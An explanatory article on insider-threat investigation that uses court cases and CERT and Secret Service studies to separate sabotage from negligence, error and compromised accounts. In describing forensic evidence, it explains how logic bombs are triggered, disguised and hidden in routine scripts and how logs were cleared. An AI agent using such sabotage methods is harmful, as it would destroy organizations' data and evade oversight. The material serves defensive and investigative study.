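# Telling malicious insiders from careless ones: the evidence investigators use, and what carries over to AI agents

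## What an insider is and what an investigator has to decide

An insider is a person who has or had authorized access to an organization's systems, data or premises. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff as well as employees. When data disappears or leaks through an insider's access, an investigator has to work out, mostly from records, whether the cause was malice, a broken rule, a slip or a stranger with a stolen password. Suppose that at 23:40 on a Tuesday an administrator's account deletes a shared directory and then its backup, and a whole department has no files the next morning.

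At least five explanations fit. The administrator may have wanted to hurt the company, which would make this sabotage, the use of access with the aim of damaging an organization's systems, data or operations, or a person in it. It may have been negligence, if the administrator was freeing disk space and knew the rule about checking with the directory's owner first, but skipped the check because it was late. It may have been an honest mistake, if the administrator meant to clear a test directory and typed the command in the wrong window. The administrator may have been a deceived insider, acting in good faith after an outsider phoned, posed as the head of the department and asked for the deletion. Or someone else may have been using the account while the administrator was asleep, which security staff call a compromised account.

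Innocent explanations can be plausible. On January 31, 2017, at about 11 pm UTC, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was trying to run a database copying tool. He suspected that an empty directory was blocking it, so he removed the directory. According to company notes quoted by InfoQ (2017), he noticed after "a second or two" that he had run the command on the primary database server. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) put the loss at roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Spammers had put a heavy load on the same database earlier that day, so an investigator looking for a hostile explanation could have found one.

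To choose among the explanations, an investigator has to answer six questions that people tend to confuse. What happened to the data? Which account did it? Who was using the account? Did that person have permission? Did they mean to do it? Did they mean to cause the harm? The investigator has to specify the target when answering the fifth question, because the GitLab engineer meant to delete a directory, but not the one that was deleted.

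For the invented deletion, the account is the same in every version and so is the damage. The other answers vary.

| Explanation | Who used the account | Permission | Meant to delete this directory | Meant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | The administrator | Often for deletions in general, never for this damage | Yes | Yes |
| Negligence | The administrator | Not without the check | Yes | No |
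| Honest mistake | The administrator | For the intended target only | No | No |
| Deception by an outsider | The administrator | Apparently, from a false source | Yes | No |
| Compromised account | Someone else | No | Usually | Usually |

A saboteur and a deceived administrator can deliberately type the same command at the same time. They differ in what they believed and wanted, which logs don't record.

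### Permission and intent come apart

Court cases show that deleting files can be an offence even when the administrator had the right to delete them, and that deleting them without that right is not always an offence.

The Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (2017) concerned an IT operations manager with full access to the systems of ClickMotive, a web-hosting company. Thomas was angry that the company had fired a friend. From Friday evening to Monday morning, he deleted 625 files of backup history, entered false contact details so that colleagues would not receive system alerts, and changed a setting so that remote access would fail at the next reboot, which would come after he had resigned. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime statute, of intentionally causing damage without authorization.

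On appeal, Thomas pointed out that his job included deleting data and taking systems offline. The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so routine maintenance counts as damage, and his employer had authorized it. He concluded that no damage he did while employed could be unauthorized. The court accepted the premises for the sake of argument but rejected the conclusion. It held that the law covers intentional damage where there was "no permission to engage in that particular act of damage." ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, but the judges thought that no reasonable employee could have believed he was free to stop the backups.

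The court decided whether the act was permitted partly by considering its purpose. The judges noted that clearing old files helps a system in the long run, and that an employer would rarely if ever authorize an employee to harm its own computers. Permission and purpose are separate questions, but where the written rules are thin, evidence about one will often serve as evidence about the other. An investigator should notice when this is happening, because they can then count a suspicion of malice twice, first as the motive and again as the reason for thinking the act unauthorized.

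The opposite case, a forbidden act with a harmless purpose, appears in the appeals court opinion reprinted with NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025). Nicole Durenleau, a compliance manager at a debt-collection firm, was at home with COVID in January 2021 when her supervisor found a letter from a Wyoming regulator on her desk. A state license had lapsed, and that day was the deadline for renewing it without a hearing. Durenleau could not remember the password for the licensing site and could not reach the firm's network. She gave her login to a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, who signed in as Durenleau, opened a spreadsheet of passwords and gave her the one she needed. The firm's rules forbade sharing credentials for any reason and keeping passwords in readable form.

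The firm sued both women and, in its application to the Supreme Court, called the episode an "extraordinary betrayal and theft." The appeals court saw two employees finishing urgent work. It held that without evidence of hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not reach current employees who break workplace computer rules. In its view, the women's access was open even if the firm's rules forbade what they did. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on March 30, 2026 (Mealey's, 2026, *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers*). The ruling did not make the conduct acceptable at work, and the firm had already fired Badaczewski for it.

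Legal permission can even outlast the job. In the Third Circuit's *United States v. Frances Eddings* (2025), a woman who had worked for a charity for about a week turned down further work, but the charity left her connected to a board member's email account for almost six more weeks. She used it to collect internal documents, which her friend Eddings then threatened to publish unless the charity paid $150,000 in claimed wages plus a 25% fee. Although the purpose was hardly innocent, the court threw out Eddings's conviction for unauthorized access, over a dissent, because the employer had taken no step to withdraw its permission and no contract tied the access to the job. A case file that calls an action "authorized" therefore needs to specify whether the system, the employer's rules or the statute allowed it. The system may allow an action that the rules prohibit, and that action may or may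 not violate the statute.

### What the definitions ask

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that began as the Computer Emergency Response Team. Communications of the ACM dates its founding to November 14, 1988, as a result of the Morris worm, a self-copying program that had just spread across the early internet. DARPA (1988), the US defense research agency behind the team, announced that the team would address the security concerns of the network's research users. CERT began working on insiders in 2001, with a study for the US Secret Service. By the seventh edition of its guide to managing insider risk (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), it had collected more than 3,000 incidents, and in all of them a court had convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. The collection therefore contains only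 settled cases, whereas an investigator with an unexplained deletion does not yet know whether the case belongs in it.

The CERT Insider Threat Center's *Insider Threat Control* (2011) gives an early definition of a malicious insider as someone who has or had authorized access to a network, system or data, who "intentionally exceeded or misused that access", and who thereby harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organization's information or systems. The definition requires the misuse to be intentional but not the harm, so, read literally, it would include the administrator who knowingly skipped the check and lost the files. CERT's separate definition of IT sabotage is narrower, since it requires using technology to direct specific harm at an organization or an individual. Adding a purpose to the general definition excludes that administrator, so that a malicious insider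 is someone who deliberately misuses access in order to harm the organization or to gain at its expense.

CISA first sorts insider threats by intent. Intentional threats are actions taken to harm an organization for personal benefit or out of a grievance. It divides unintentional threats into negligence and accident. Negligent insiders generally know the security rules but "choose to ignore them", for example by letting someone follow them through a secure door or dismissing reminders to install updates. Accidents include sending a sensitive document to a competitor by mistyping an email address. CISA also counts opening an infected attachment as an accident, whereas *Our Approach*, from the US non-profit research organization MITRE, has a separate type for the "outsmarted" insider, whom an adversary has tricked. MITRE makes this distinction because employees who were honestly mistaken or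 deceived are more likely to feel helpless and give up on vigilance if their firm sends them to remedial training as if they had been careless.

Negligence and sabotage are harder to tell apart than these lists suggest. CISA's own examples of sabotage include deliberately failing to follow maintenance or IT procedures to cause harm. A skipped procedure can therefore be negligence or sabotage, depending only on whether the person meant to cause harm.

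### What the records can show

Gardner and colleagues list 40 kinds of record an organization can use, 25 of them technical. A few matter most for investigating the deletion at 23:40.

Login logs record which account signed in, when and from which machine. They also record failed attempts, which can indicate that someone is posing as another user. Remote-access logs add the address that a connection to the company network came from. Both kinds of log identify accounts and machines, and an investigator who treats them as identifying people can accuse the wrong person. According to the Department of Justice, Jonathan Eubanks deleted all the files on a private security company's server in January 2013, after resigning from the company. He used remote-access software that he had secretly installed on a co-worker's computer, so the trail led first to that computer.

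Badge records help investigators tell whether an account's owner is the one using it. Someone else probably is if the account is active at an office desk when its owner has not entered the building, or if it logs in remotely while the owner is inside. This check would have flagged Durenleau's account at once. It would have been right that someone else was using the account, but treating that as an attack would have been a mistake. Badge records can also misidentify who entered the building. When Thomas went into the office on the Sunday to plant his remote-access failure, he got in with another employee's credentials.

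File-access and file-change logs show which files an account opened, altered or deleted, and in what order. The deletion of the backup may be less damning than it looks, because some backup systems copy deletions automatically, and two log entries may then reflect one decision. A command history, the list of instructions typed in a session, can help to settle whether that happened. It can also reveal a mistyped path, a check made beforehand or a hurried attempt to undo the damage, but an administrator can usually edit or erase it. Even an intact history would have shown only which server the GitLab engineer's command ran on, so he had to explain which server he thought he was using.

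Help-desk tickets can help show whether an administrator had permission to make a change. Gardner and colleagues suggest comparing them with logs of system changes to find administrators' unauthorized work. A ticket requesting the removal of the directory would largely clear the administrator, unless the request came from an impostor. A missing ticket proves less, because it is consistent with sabotage, carelessness or an informal spoken request.

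Email and chat come closest to recording what people wanted, but it is easy to read too much into them. The day after the license scramble, Badaczewski emailed the password spreadsheet to Durenleau's private address with a smiley face as the subject line. The firm's lawyer told the appeals court that it was a winking face and evidence of an intent to deceive. The judges noted that Durenleau's private and work addresses began with the same name, that the file went to the work address eighteen minutes later, and that the first email looked like an accident.

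Personnel files record discipline, performance reviews and resignations, which can suggest a motive. The CERT Insider Threat Center reported that almost all the saboteurs in its database had shown warning signs such as conflicts with colleagues or rule violations. But a grievance on file is ambiguous. Durenleau had complained of sexual harassment, which a suspicious employer could treat as a motive, but the appeals court thought the timing made the firm's lawsuit look preemptive or even retaliatory.

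The time of day is weak evidence on its own. Of CERT's 123 sabotage cases, 35% took place outside working hours and 26% within them, and the time of the remaining 39% was unknown. The same document warns that system administrators typically connect remotely after hours as part of their normal work, so a rule that flags late connections will produce many false alarms if a company applies it to everyone.

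In *An Investigation into a Digital Forensic Model*, Al-Morjan (2010) simulated eight email attacks on a network to test which signs distinguish insiders from outsiders. Among the usual shortcuts, the location of the attack gave no correct answer in five simulations, and authorized access failed in three. Al-Morjan calls access useless as a test where a password is blank or shared. Comparing the recorded activity with the account owner's job worked in seven. Eight simulations run by the method's own inventor are weak evidence for a success rate, but the comparison makes sense because an intruder can steal a password more easily than imitate the owner's working routine. It is less useful when the suspect is an actual administrator, whose routine work includes deleting data.

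After putting the records in order, investigators question the person, and the answers can matter more than any log. ClickMotive's staff and outside experts testified that Thomas's changes did not fit a malfunction, normal maintenance or a novice's mistakes, which ruled out most of the other explanations. Thomas told the FBI that he was frustrated with the company and wanted to make the job harder for whoever replaced him. A couple of weeks after that weekend, before any agent had contacted him, he had also told his fired friend that he might have broken the law. When the friend asked which law, Thomas named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

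## The first sabotage prosecutions: showing that a deletion was no accident

Unlike Thomas, who came close to confessing to his friend and then to the FBI, Timothy Lloyd denied everything. His trial in 2000 was the first federal criminal prosecution of computer sabotage, according to Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison*. The jury had to decide whether a mass deletion at his former employer was deliberate and whether Lloyd was responsible, and the best evidence was a few lines of text on a damaged disk.

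Those lines were a logic bomb, code that someone plants to do damage on a set date or when a set condition is met. One part checks the condition each time it runs, and another does the damage once the condition is true. The author attaches the code to something the computer runs anyway, such as the login procedure or a daily maintenance job. By the time the damage happens, the author can be far away and no longer have access. But until then the code stays on a disk for weeks or months, as written evidence of the plan.

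### Omega Engineering

Omega Engineering made measuring instruments in New Jersey for customers that included NASA and the US Navy. Timothy Lloyd had installed and maintained the computer network at its plant. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd* (2001), Omega fired him on July 10, 1996, citing repeated physical intimidation of colleagues. On July 31 the central server would not start. More than 1,200 programs were gone, including the instructions for the plant's machines. The U.S. Department of Justice put the cost at more than $10 million.

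The plant manager, Jim Ferguson, looked for the backup tapes and couldn't find them. According to trial testimony reported in Computerworld's *The Omega Files* (2000), Lloyd had collected them from the human resources department on July 1. He had also moved programs from individual workstations to the server shortly before he left. Lloyd told Ferguson he had no tapes, but in late August Secret Service agents searched his house and found two, both blank. Someone had reformatted them the day before Ferguson came to the house to ask for them. This was suspicious, but centralizing files is ordinary administration, and nobody had yet shown what made the server fail.

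Ontrack, a data-recovery company, copied the damaged disks and worked on the copies. Users of Omega's system could normally retrieve a deleted file, but a further command, "purge", erased the record of where the file's pieces were stored. The contents stayed on the disk in scattered fragments, with no record of which belonged together. Ontrack never recovered the manufacturing programs. A short run of text is easier to find than a large program, though, and Greg Olson, who directed the firm's recovery work, searched the raw disk for phrases that deletion commands usually contain. He found several, including "purge", and pieced together six lines from the surrounding text.

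The lines of code contained a date, July 30, 1996, and a login to an account called 12345, which had full control of the server and no password. The fifth line ran a program on everything on the server, with a switch that answered yes to any confirmation prompt. The last line was a purge command.

The program was not a normal part of the network software. Olson extracted 670 programs from the disk and tried each of them. One appeared to be DELTREE, a standard Microsoft tool for deleting whole directories, but someone had changed the message it displayed for each item from "deleting" to "fixing". This matched what an employee had seen on the morning of July 31, when he logged on and a message about a repair to the operating system appeared just before the server crashed.

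Olson then tested the lines on an exact copy of the server, changing only the clock. He set it to January 1, 1996, and logged on, and nothing unusual happened, nor did it on April 30 or July 30. When he set it to July 31, everything on the system was deleted. The test showed that these lines were enough to cause the loss and that they became active the day after the date written in them, but it couldn't show who had written them.

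*Spotlight On* (Collins, Cappelli and colleagues, 2013), a CERT paper on programmers who attack their employers, summarizes an anonymous case that closely matches Omega's and states that the malicious software was never found. Olson's testimony contradicts that claim, unless the claim is only that nobody found an intact original.

He also found three similar sets of lines, dated February 21, April 21 and May 30, 1996. One of them targeted a small test folder instead of the whole server. The May version was otherwise set up exactly like the final one. These traces are the strongest evidence against an accident, because whoever tested the commands on a small folder months beforehand knew what they would do.

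Still, rehearsal isn't suspicious in itself. A careful administrator building a cleanup tool would also start with a test folder, and Lloyd had announced a cleanup of the plant's computers in June 1996. But someone building such a tool would have no reason to make it erase the whole server, and even less reason to make it tell users it was repairing the server.

Prosecutors used Lloyd's time cards to connect him to the tests. The Justice Department announced that he had stayed late on exactly those three evenings, but according to the appeals opinion, he had stayed late on those days "or just days earlier." It is hard to judge how strong this evidence is without knowing how often Lloyd stayed late in other weeks. A hard drive from his house was much better evidence. Olson found the same commands on it, and according to Computerworld it also held Lloyd's checkbook software and personal letters.

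The defense argued that the deletion could have been an accident or another employee's work. Computerworld's *Guilty network manager destroyed his own network* reports that Lloyd's lawyer told the jury in closing that prosecutors had "a time bomb theory, an idea" but no solid proof. Olson argued that the commands were too specific to be an accident.

The defense weakened the prosecution's claim that only Lloyd had full control of the server. One of the programmers who had tried to recover the files conceded on cross-examination that at least seven employees had full control, and a man who had helped install the network testified that anyone who logged on had it. An Ontrack witness said that nobody had asked him to check whether the attack had come in by modem. Because access couldn't single out Lloyd, the case against him depended heavily on the drive from his house.

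The evidence about Lloyd's character and motive was also weaker than it first appeared. Nine former employees testified they had never had problems with him. His last review, which prosecutors called substandard, rated him 7 out of 10, meaning "often exceeds expectations." Ferguson had warmly recommended him to W. L. Gore, where Lloyd was applying for a job, but told the jury that the recommendation had been nothing but lies. The defense said the firing came without warning, so Lloyd had no motive before it, and that he had no access afterwards.

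A delayed trigger resolves the point about access, but the point about motive is harder to answer. Ferguson did not decide to fire Lloyd until late June, four months after the first test. Prosecutors replied that Lloyd had lost a supervisor's post in 1995 and expected to leave. He had approached Gore at a job fair in late May and was willing to take up to $12,000 less than Omega paid him. The job search fits the timing of the third test well, but does little to explain why he would have started in February.

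After deliberating for 12 hours over three days, the jury convicted Lloyd of sabotage and acquitted him of transporting stolen equipment. Three days later a juror told the court that she was uneasy about her vote because, during deliberations, she had seen a television report about the Love Bug, a virus that was spreading worldwide by email. The judge ordered a new trial. In October 2001 the Third Circuit reinstated the conviction, partly because nobody at trial had argued that Lloyd attacked remotely. The judges also listed evidence that the defense had left unchallenged, including the matching commands, the tests, and Lloyd's remark to Gore's staff on the day of the crash that "everybody's job at Omega is in jeopardy."

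### UBS PaineWebber

On March 4, 2002, at 9:30 am, a logic bomb began deleting files on more than 1,000 computers at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber. Assessment and repairs cost more than $3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2006). The argument was over who had planted the bomb. Roger Duronio, a systems administrator, had resigned ten days before the deletions began.

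Government experts testified that someone had used Duronio's account to write, change and install the code. An account doesn't prove who used it, as Durenleau's borrowed login showed, but there was also a direct link to Duronio's home computer. A summary by Collins and colleagues that matches this case describes the link as remote connections and snippets of code sent between the home computer and the company network. An impostor would have needed control of Duronio's computer as well as his password.

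Prosecutors said the motive was money. Duronio had expected a bonus of $50,000 and received $32,500 in 2002. But according to the indictment, as summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2002), he was building the code from about November 2001. The payment itself therefore can't have prompted the work, although he may have learned of the cut earlier, and he had complained repeatedly about his pay.

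His bets against the company are more revealing. In February and March, Duronio spent about $21,762 on 318 put option contracts, which gain value when the share price falls. All were due to expire on March 15. On the day he resigned, he walked straight from the office to his broker, who remembered him saying something like "God knows what I can do to get even." Another broker testified that Duronio insisted, against advice, on betting $20,000 that the stock would plummet within days. He placed his last trade on March 1. The share price held steady and he lost the whole investment.

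Duronio's options paid off only if something bad happened to the company very soon, and a careless administrator can't plan around damage he doesn't know is coming. Spite might lead an angry former employee to buy such options, but it wouldn't by itself explain the timing. The purchases were also evidence from outside the computer system. A colleague who wanted to frame Duronio could have misused his computer account, but would have had trouble getting him to buy the options.

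Duronio did blame a colleague. UBS and its contractor had destroyed that colleague's hard drives without the government's knowledge, and Duronio argued that this had made his trial unfair. In *USA v. Duronio* (2009), the Third Circuit upheld his conviction for substantially the reasons the trial judge had given. The company had acted independently of the government, and the defense had not shown bad faith. The court added that the defense could have called the colleague as a witness. The ruling settled the legal question, but nobody could search the destroyed drives for the same code. The disks of everyone with the relevant access should be preserved before an investigation settles on one suspect.

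The jury convicted Duronio in July 2006 of computer fraud and securities fraud and acquitted him on two counts of mail fraud. The judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

### Fannie Mae: two scripts by one engineer

Rajendrasinh Makwana was a contractor at the mortgage company Fannie Mae, where his group's ordinary work included writing scripts (short programs that automate tasks). On October 10 or 11, 2008, he created a script that changed settings on the company's Unix servers without his supervisor's permission. Fannie Mae dismissed him for it early in the afternoon of October 24. *Fired Engineer at Fannie Mae Accused of Planting Malware Time Bomb* (Prince, 2009) reports that the FBI's affidavit did not treat that script as malicious.

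Makwana's access stayed open until late that evening. At 2:53 pm someone used his user ID to sign in to a development server that only 10 to 20 people could access. The sign-in came from an address that the network had last assigned to his company laptop, according to the affidavit quoted in Network Computing's *Fannie Mae Contractor Indicted For Logic Bomb*. Five days later, a senior engineer happened to scroll to the bottom of a script that ran every day at 9 am to check the servers' connections to storage. He found a second script below about a page of blank lines.

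Inman (2009) gives the fullest account of what the code would have done. It would have spread to all of the company's roughly 4,000 servers, disabled logins and cleared the logs, including the record of that afternoon's session. Then it would have wiped the data, destroyed the backup software and switched the machines off. Because nobody had run the code, examiners could read the whole plan without having to reconstruct it.

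| Feature | Script of October 10 or 11 | Script of October 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | None from his supervisor | None |
| Trigger | None reported | January 31, 2009 |
| Hiding place | None reported | Below blank lines in a legitimate daily script |
| Scope | Settings on Unix servers | All data, logs and backup software |
| Timing | While he was working normally | Within two hours of his dismissal |

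Makwana had no permission for either script, so permission doesn't distinguish them. An honest error in an automated script can also reach every server, so scope helps less than it seems to. The timing gives a motive, but he had until the end of the day to return his laptop, so it was not remarkable that he was logged in. The hiding place and the log-clearing are much stronger evidence of intent. The trigger is further evidence, because a delay of more than three months would have separated the damage from his departure.

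Much less is known about the first script, which weakens the comparison. Reports also differ on what kind of error it was. Finextra's *Fannie Mae IT contractor indicted for planting malware bomb* says Makwana created it "erroneously", while Dark Reading's *IT Worker Indicted For Setting Malware Bomb At Fannie Mae* says he distributed it unintentionally. It was either negligence or an honest mistake, depending on whether he released it knowingly. But the FBI did not present the first script as an earlier attack, even though it had every incentive to do so.

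A jury convicted Makwana in October 2010. He received a 41-month prison sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010).

### Why planted code is the easier case

Administrators routinely schedule jobs for later dates and test commands before using them, so neither habit points to malice unless the job or command is destructive. Rehearsing a deletion shows that its author knew what it would do. Disguising it shows that he expected other people to stop it if they understood it. A delay of weeks or months makes a last-minute slip very unlikely. Carelessness could explain a bad line of code, but in Lloyd's case it couldn't also explain the rehearsal, the false message and the date.

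Most insiders who do harm leave no evidence like this. Collins and colleagues found that the insider used programming techniques in only 49 of the more than 700 cases in CERT's database, about 7%. Even in those 49, the most common method was to use access that the organization had granted. The administrator who deletes a shared directory at 23:40 needs two commands, which take effect at once, so investigators have no trigger date to read and no hidden file to reconstruct.

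In such cases investigators have to infer intent from the surrounding actions. One developer in the CERT paper, on a month's notice, signed in during working hours and deleted several pieces of unfinished software. He then changed the main password, altered the logs and reported that he was having trouble logging in. The deletions alone could have been a mistake, but he must have made the false report deliberately.

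A former employee of a court-records service was harder to catch. He changed customers' user names by a single character and made small edits that slowed the database. Each change alone could pass for a typing error or clumsy programming. The company copied its servers, diverted the intruder's connections to the copies, and worked with his internet provider to trace the intrusions to his home computer.

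## What the Secret Service and CERT found in 49 sabotage cases

An investigator needs to know what saboteurs usually do to infer intent from someone's actions around the time of a loss. Before 2005, investigators had little to consult except surveys, workshops and accounts of individual offenders. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage, combining the US Secret Service's experience of studying offenders with CERT's technical knowledge. CERT's later models and case collection grew out of that work.

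### How the researchers chose and read the cases

The 49 incidents took place in the United States between 1996 and 2002, in sectors the government considers critical, such as banking, telecommunications and public health. The researchers found them in news and court databases and in the Secret Service's files on computer fraud. They included only insiders who had "intentionally exceeded or misused" authorized access mainly to commit sabotage or harm a particular person, and left out those who mainly wanted money or information.

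The researchers adapted an approach from earlier Secret Service work on how to recognize potentially violent people before they act. They started each case from the damage and worked backward to when the insider first had the idea, looking for anything the insider had done or said along the way. They read investigative reports, court records and press coverage, and interviewed people at 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' offices. They used this material to answer several hundred questions about each case. When they couldn't answer a question about a case, they left that case out of the percentage, so some percentages are based on fewer than 49 cases.

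They interviewed only one of the insiders. What the study reports about motives therefore comes almost entirely from investigators, employers and court papers.

Working backward from known sabotage can also make ambiguous acts look like parts of a plan. The study opens with a case that closely matches Omega's. According to the study's summary, the administrator centralized the company's software on one server and intimidated a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. The summary doesn't mention the testimony that Lloyd had collected the tapes from the human resources department, or that centralizing the software may have been ordinary administration.

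Some cases were less clear than Omega's. A city employee who had missed a promotion to finance director deleted files from his own computer and a coworker's the day before the new director started. City officials and the lead detective disagreed about whether all the files had been recovered. Nobody brought charges, and the city let him resign. Overall, 90% of the insiders faced criminal charges, and 88% of those were found guilty or pleaded no contest, so about a fifth of all the insiders in the study were neither found guilty nor pleaded no contest.

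### Motive and conduct

In 92% of the cases, a specific event or series of events triggered the insider's actions. The most common trigger was losing the job (47%), followed by a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). Before the incident, 85% of the insiders held a grievance, nearly always about work. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the incidents.

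The revenge figure is less informative than it looks because the researchers had already excluded people who were mainly after money. The triggering events are more useful to an investigator because they have dates. Makwana's second script at Fannie Mae appeared within two hours of his dismissal. Asking colleagues about a suspect's mood is less reliable. Other people regarded only 57% of the insiders as disgruntled, so an investigator learns little from hearing that an administrator seemed happy.

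Before the incident, 80% of the insiders had worried someone by their behavior, which included arguing with coworkers, arriving late, missing work and doing poor work. Only 31% had a disciplinary record. The researchers concluded that 62% had planned the harm. In 47% of the cases the insider made overt preparations, such as stealing copies of backups, and in 27% these included technical steps such as building and testing a logic bomb.

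In 31% of the cases, other people knew something about the insider's plans or activities, and most of those people were coworkers. One in five insiders made a direct threat, but only a single insider made the threat to the target. An investigator who wants to know what a suspect intended should therefore talk to the suspect's friends and colleagues as well as managers.

Planning is the most useful of these findings for separating malice from error, because people don't plan their mistakes. But the researchers counted even centralizing critical files as a technical preparation, and an employee could do that for innocent reasons. Lateness and poor performance are much less useful, because they would fit a careless employee at least as well as a vengeful one.

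In one case, a technician emailed his employer that if he had to take on modem repairs, he would do them "with very little effort and no attention to detail." If he had then botched a repair and done nothing else, it would have been hard to classify as negligence or sabotage, because he had promised to do the job badly but had not said that he wanted to harm the company.

Several weeks after he resigned, he used bogus accounts he had created to change the company's administrative passwords and delete its entire billing system and two databases. He had already emailed a relative and a former coworker that he intended to harm the company. The emails and the accounts are much better evidence of malice than his remark about modems.

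### Access and detection

Most of the insiders (86%) held technical jobs, and 57% received full administrator access when they were hired. Only 43% of all the insiders still had authorized access when they attacked. Employers had disabled access for another 31%, who got in anyway, and had failed to disable it for the remaining 26%.

This makes intent easier to establish in most of the cases than in the deletion at 23:40. One application developer, laid off just before Christmas, waited three weeks and then signed in with a former coworker's password. He put pornographic images on the company's website and emailed customers their own usernames and passwords. The first investigation failed to identify him, and about six weeks later he returned and falsified 4,000 pricing records. Investigators had to identify the attacker, but they had no reason to suspect an accident.

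Only 30% of the insiders used their own username and password. In 33% of the cases they used another person's, and in 20% they used an unauthorized account they had created. Some used shared accounts. Keeney and colleagues warn that even a username that points to an insider needs corroboration, because someone else may be trying to frame that person.

The case most like the administrator's deletion involved a lead developer who erased the hard drive of his company laptop after a demotion and a pay cut. He had made sure he held the only copy of an important program's source code, and there were no backups. The company spent several months recovering the code from him, so he had evidently kept a copy. Erasing a laptop can be routine, but deleting the company's copy of the code while keeping one for himself is hard to explain as carelessness.

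An attack's timing and cost are weak evidence of intent. In the study, 58% of the attacks took place outside normal working hours, but administrators often work then anyway. Losses ranged from $500 to tens of millions of dollars, and 42% of the organizations lost $20,000 or less, an amount that an honest mistake can easily exceed.

Most of the attacks were discovered because data looked wrong or a system stopped working, and people outside the security staff detected 71% of them. Investigators identified 75% of the insiders by manual methods alone. System logs helped identify the insider in 70% of the cases. Investigators used remote-access logs in 73% of those cases, file-access logs in 37%, and file-change logs in 37%. In 24% of all cases, investigators confirmed the identification by examining the insider's home equipment.

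These figures measure how well the evidence identified the insider. The study has no matching figures for evidence of intent, because it included only intentional cases. The closest are its figures on concealment. In 76% of the cases, the insider tried to hide their identity (31%), their actions (12%) or both (33%), for example by altering records or faking a network address.

The timing of concealment matters, but the percentages don't separate concealment before the act from concealment after it. An administrator who creates a secret account before deleting a directory has prepared to avoid blame. One who erases the command history afterward may be hiding sabotage, or may have panicked after an embarrassing mistake. About a quarter of the saboteurs hid nothing, so a lack of concealment doesn't rule out malice.

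### A model of how sabotage develops

In *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) looked for common patterns over time in 30 of the 49 cases, those with enough information in their files. They used system dynamics, a way of modeling problems in which effects feed back into their own causes. This feedback can amplify a change (a reinforcing loop) or counteract it (a balancing loop).

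The model includes two kinds of warning sign, behavioral and technical precursors. Each is an action, event or condition that "precedes and is associated with malicious insider activity." Behavioral precursors involve personal or interpersonal behavior and could include a fight with a coworker. Technical precursors involve a computer or electronic media and could include creating a hidden account.

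CERT's workshops used an invented employee called Ian because the real case files were too sensitive for teaching. For four years he was the only system administrator at iAssemble, a growing company that depended on software he had built.

In the first loop, managers exercise little control, and each freedom they allow makes an employee expect more. Ian grew used to running the company's systems as he liked. Then a change, known in the model as a precipitating event, takes away the freedom or recognition. For Ian, that happened when someone else became lead administrator. In the real cases, insiders were disappointed by, for example, a smaller bonus or a reprimand for storing personal files on the company's computers.

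The second loop starts when the disappointed employee begins to behave badly and managers respond with sanctions, such as a reprimand, a demotion or reduced access. Sanctions sometimes stop the misconduct, but they can also deepen the grievance, which leads to more misconduct and further sanctions. Moore and colleagues think the employee's personal predispositions largely determine which happens. An employee who behaves worse after a sanction may therefore be reacting to it, and may not have been planning an attack all along.

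In the third loop, the aggrieved insider makes technical preparations. He may gain a way into the system that the organization doesn't know about, which makes his activity harder to discover and may embolden him to go further. Ian planted a logic bomb through a coworker's account, which he could access because the two had shared passwords months earlier.

Such hidden routes can have innocent origins. Moore and colleagues describe a manager who gives a developer the administrator password during a busy period, then forgets or leaves the company without telling anyone. Management then no longer knows about the route, even though the developer once had permission to use it. An investigator who finds undocumented access should learn how it arose before treating it as preparation for an attack.

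Moore and colleagues call the fourth loop the trust trap. Managers who trust an employee may monitor less or let existing checks lapse. They then find fewer warning signs, conclude that the risk is low even though it may be rising, and trust the employee even more.

The same mechanism can work against a suspect. Moore and colleagues recommend closer monitoring of employees who worry their managers, which will turn up more irregularities. That may prevent an attack, but it distorts comparisons between people. If two administrators have equally untidy habits and the company watches only one of them, only that one will have a long record of irregularities. Before treating such a record as evidence of malice, an investigator should check how closely the company watched everyone else.

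Moore and colleagues also made seven general observations and gave a figure from their 30 cases for each.

| Observation | Share of the 30 cases | Examples from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Personal predispositions contributed to the risk | All | Bullying, arrests, addiction |
| Unmet expectations led to disgruntlement | All | No promotion, loss of authority |
| Stressful events made sabotage more likely | 97% | Reprimands, demotion, divorce |
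| Organizations ignored behavioral precursors | 97% drew concern beforehand | Conflicts, absence, poor performance |
| Organizations missed technical precursors | 87% | Hacker tools, hidden accounts, missing backups |
| Insiders had access unknown to management | 75% | Secret accounts, unauthorized modems |
| Weak access controls made the attack easier | 93% | Unattended computers, accounts left open |

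The percentages are high partly because the categories are broad. The predispositions include panic attacks, seizure disorders and problems with personal hygiene. The stressful events include a death in the family and the arrival of a new supervisor. Many people who never harm an employer would match at least one item on each list.

The list of technical precursors is a problem for judging intent because it includes failing to make backups and failing to document software, which are also ordinary forms of carelessness. Under the definition, a missing backup is a precursor only if it is connected with malicious activity. An investigator who calls it one while still deciding whether the loss was malicious has already assumed that it was.

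### No careless insiders to compare

Keeney and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may not represent those that never reached the press, a court or the Secret Service. They say companies keep quiet for reasons that include too little damage, too little evidence and fear of bad publicity. The lack of evidence is especially relevant here, because it means the cases in which intent is hardest to establish are more likely to go unreported.

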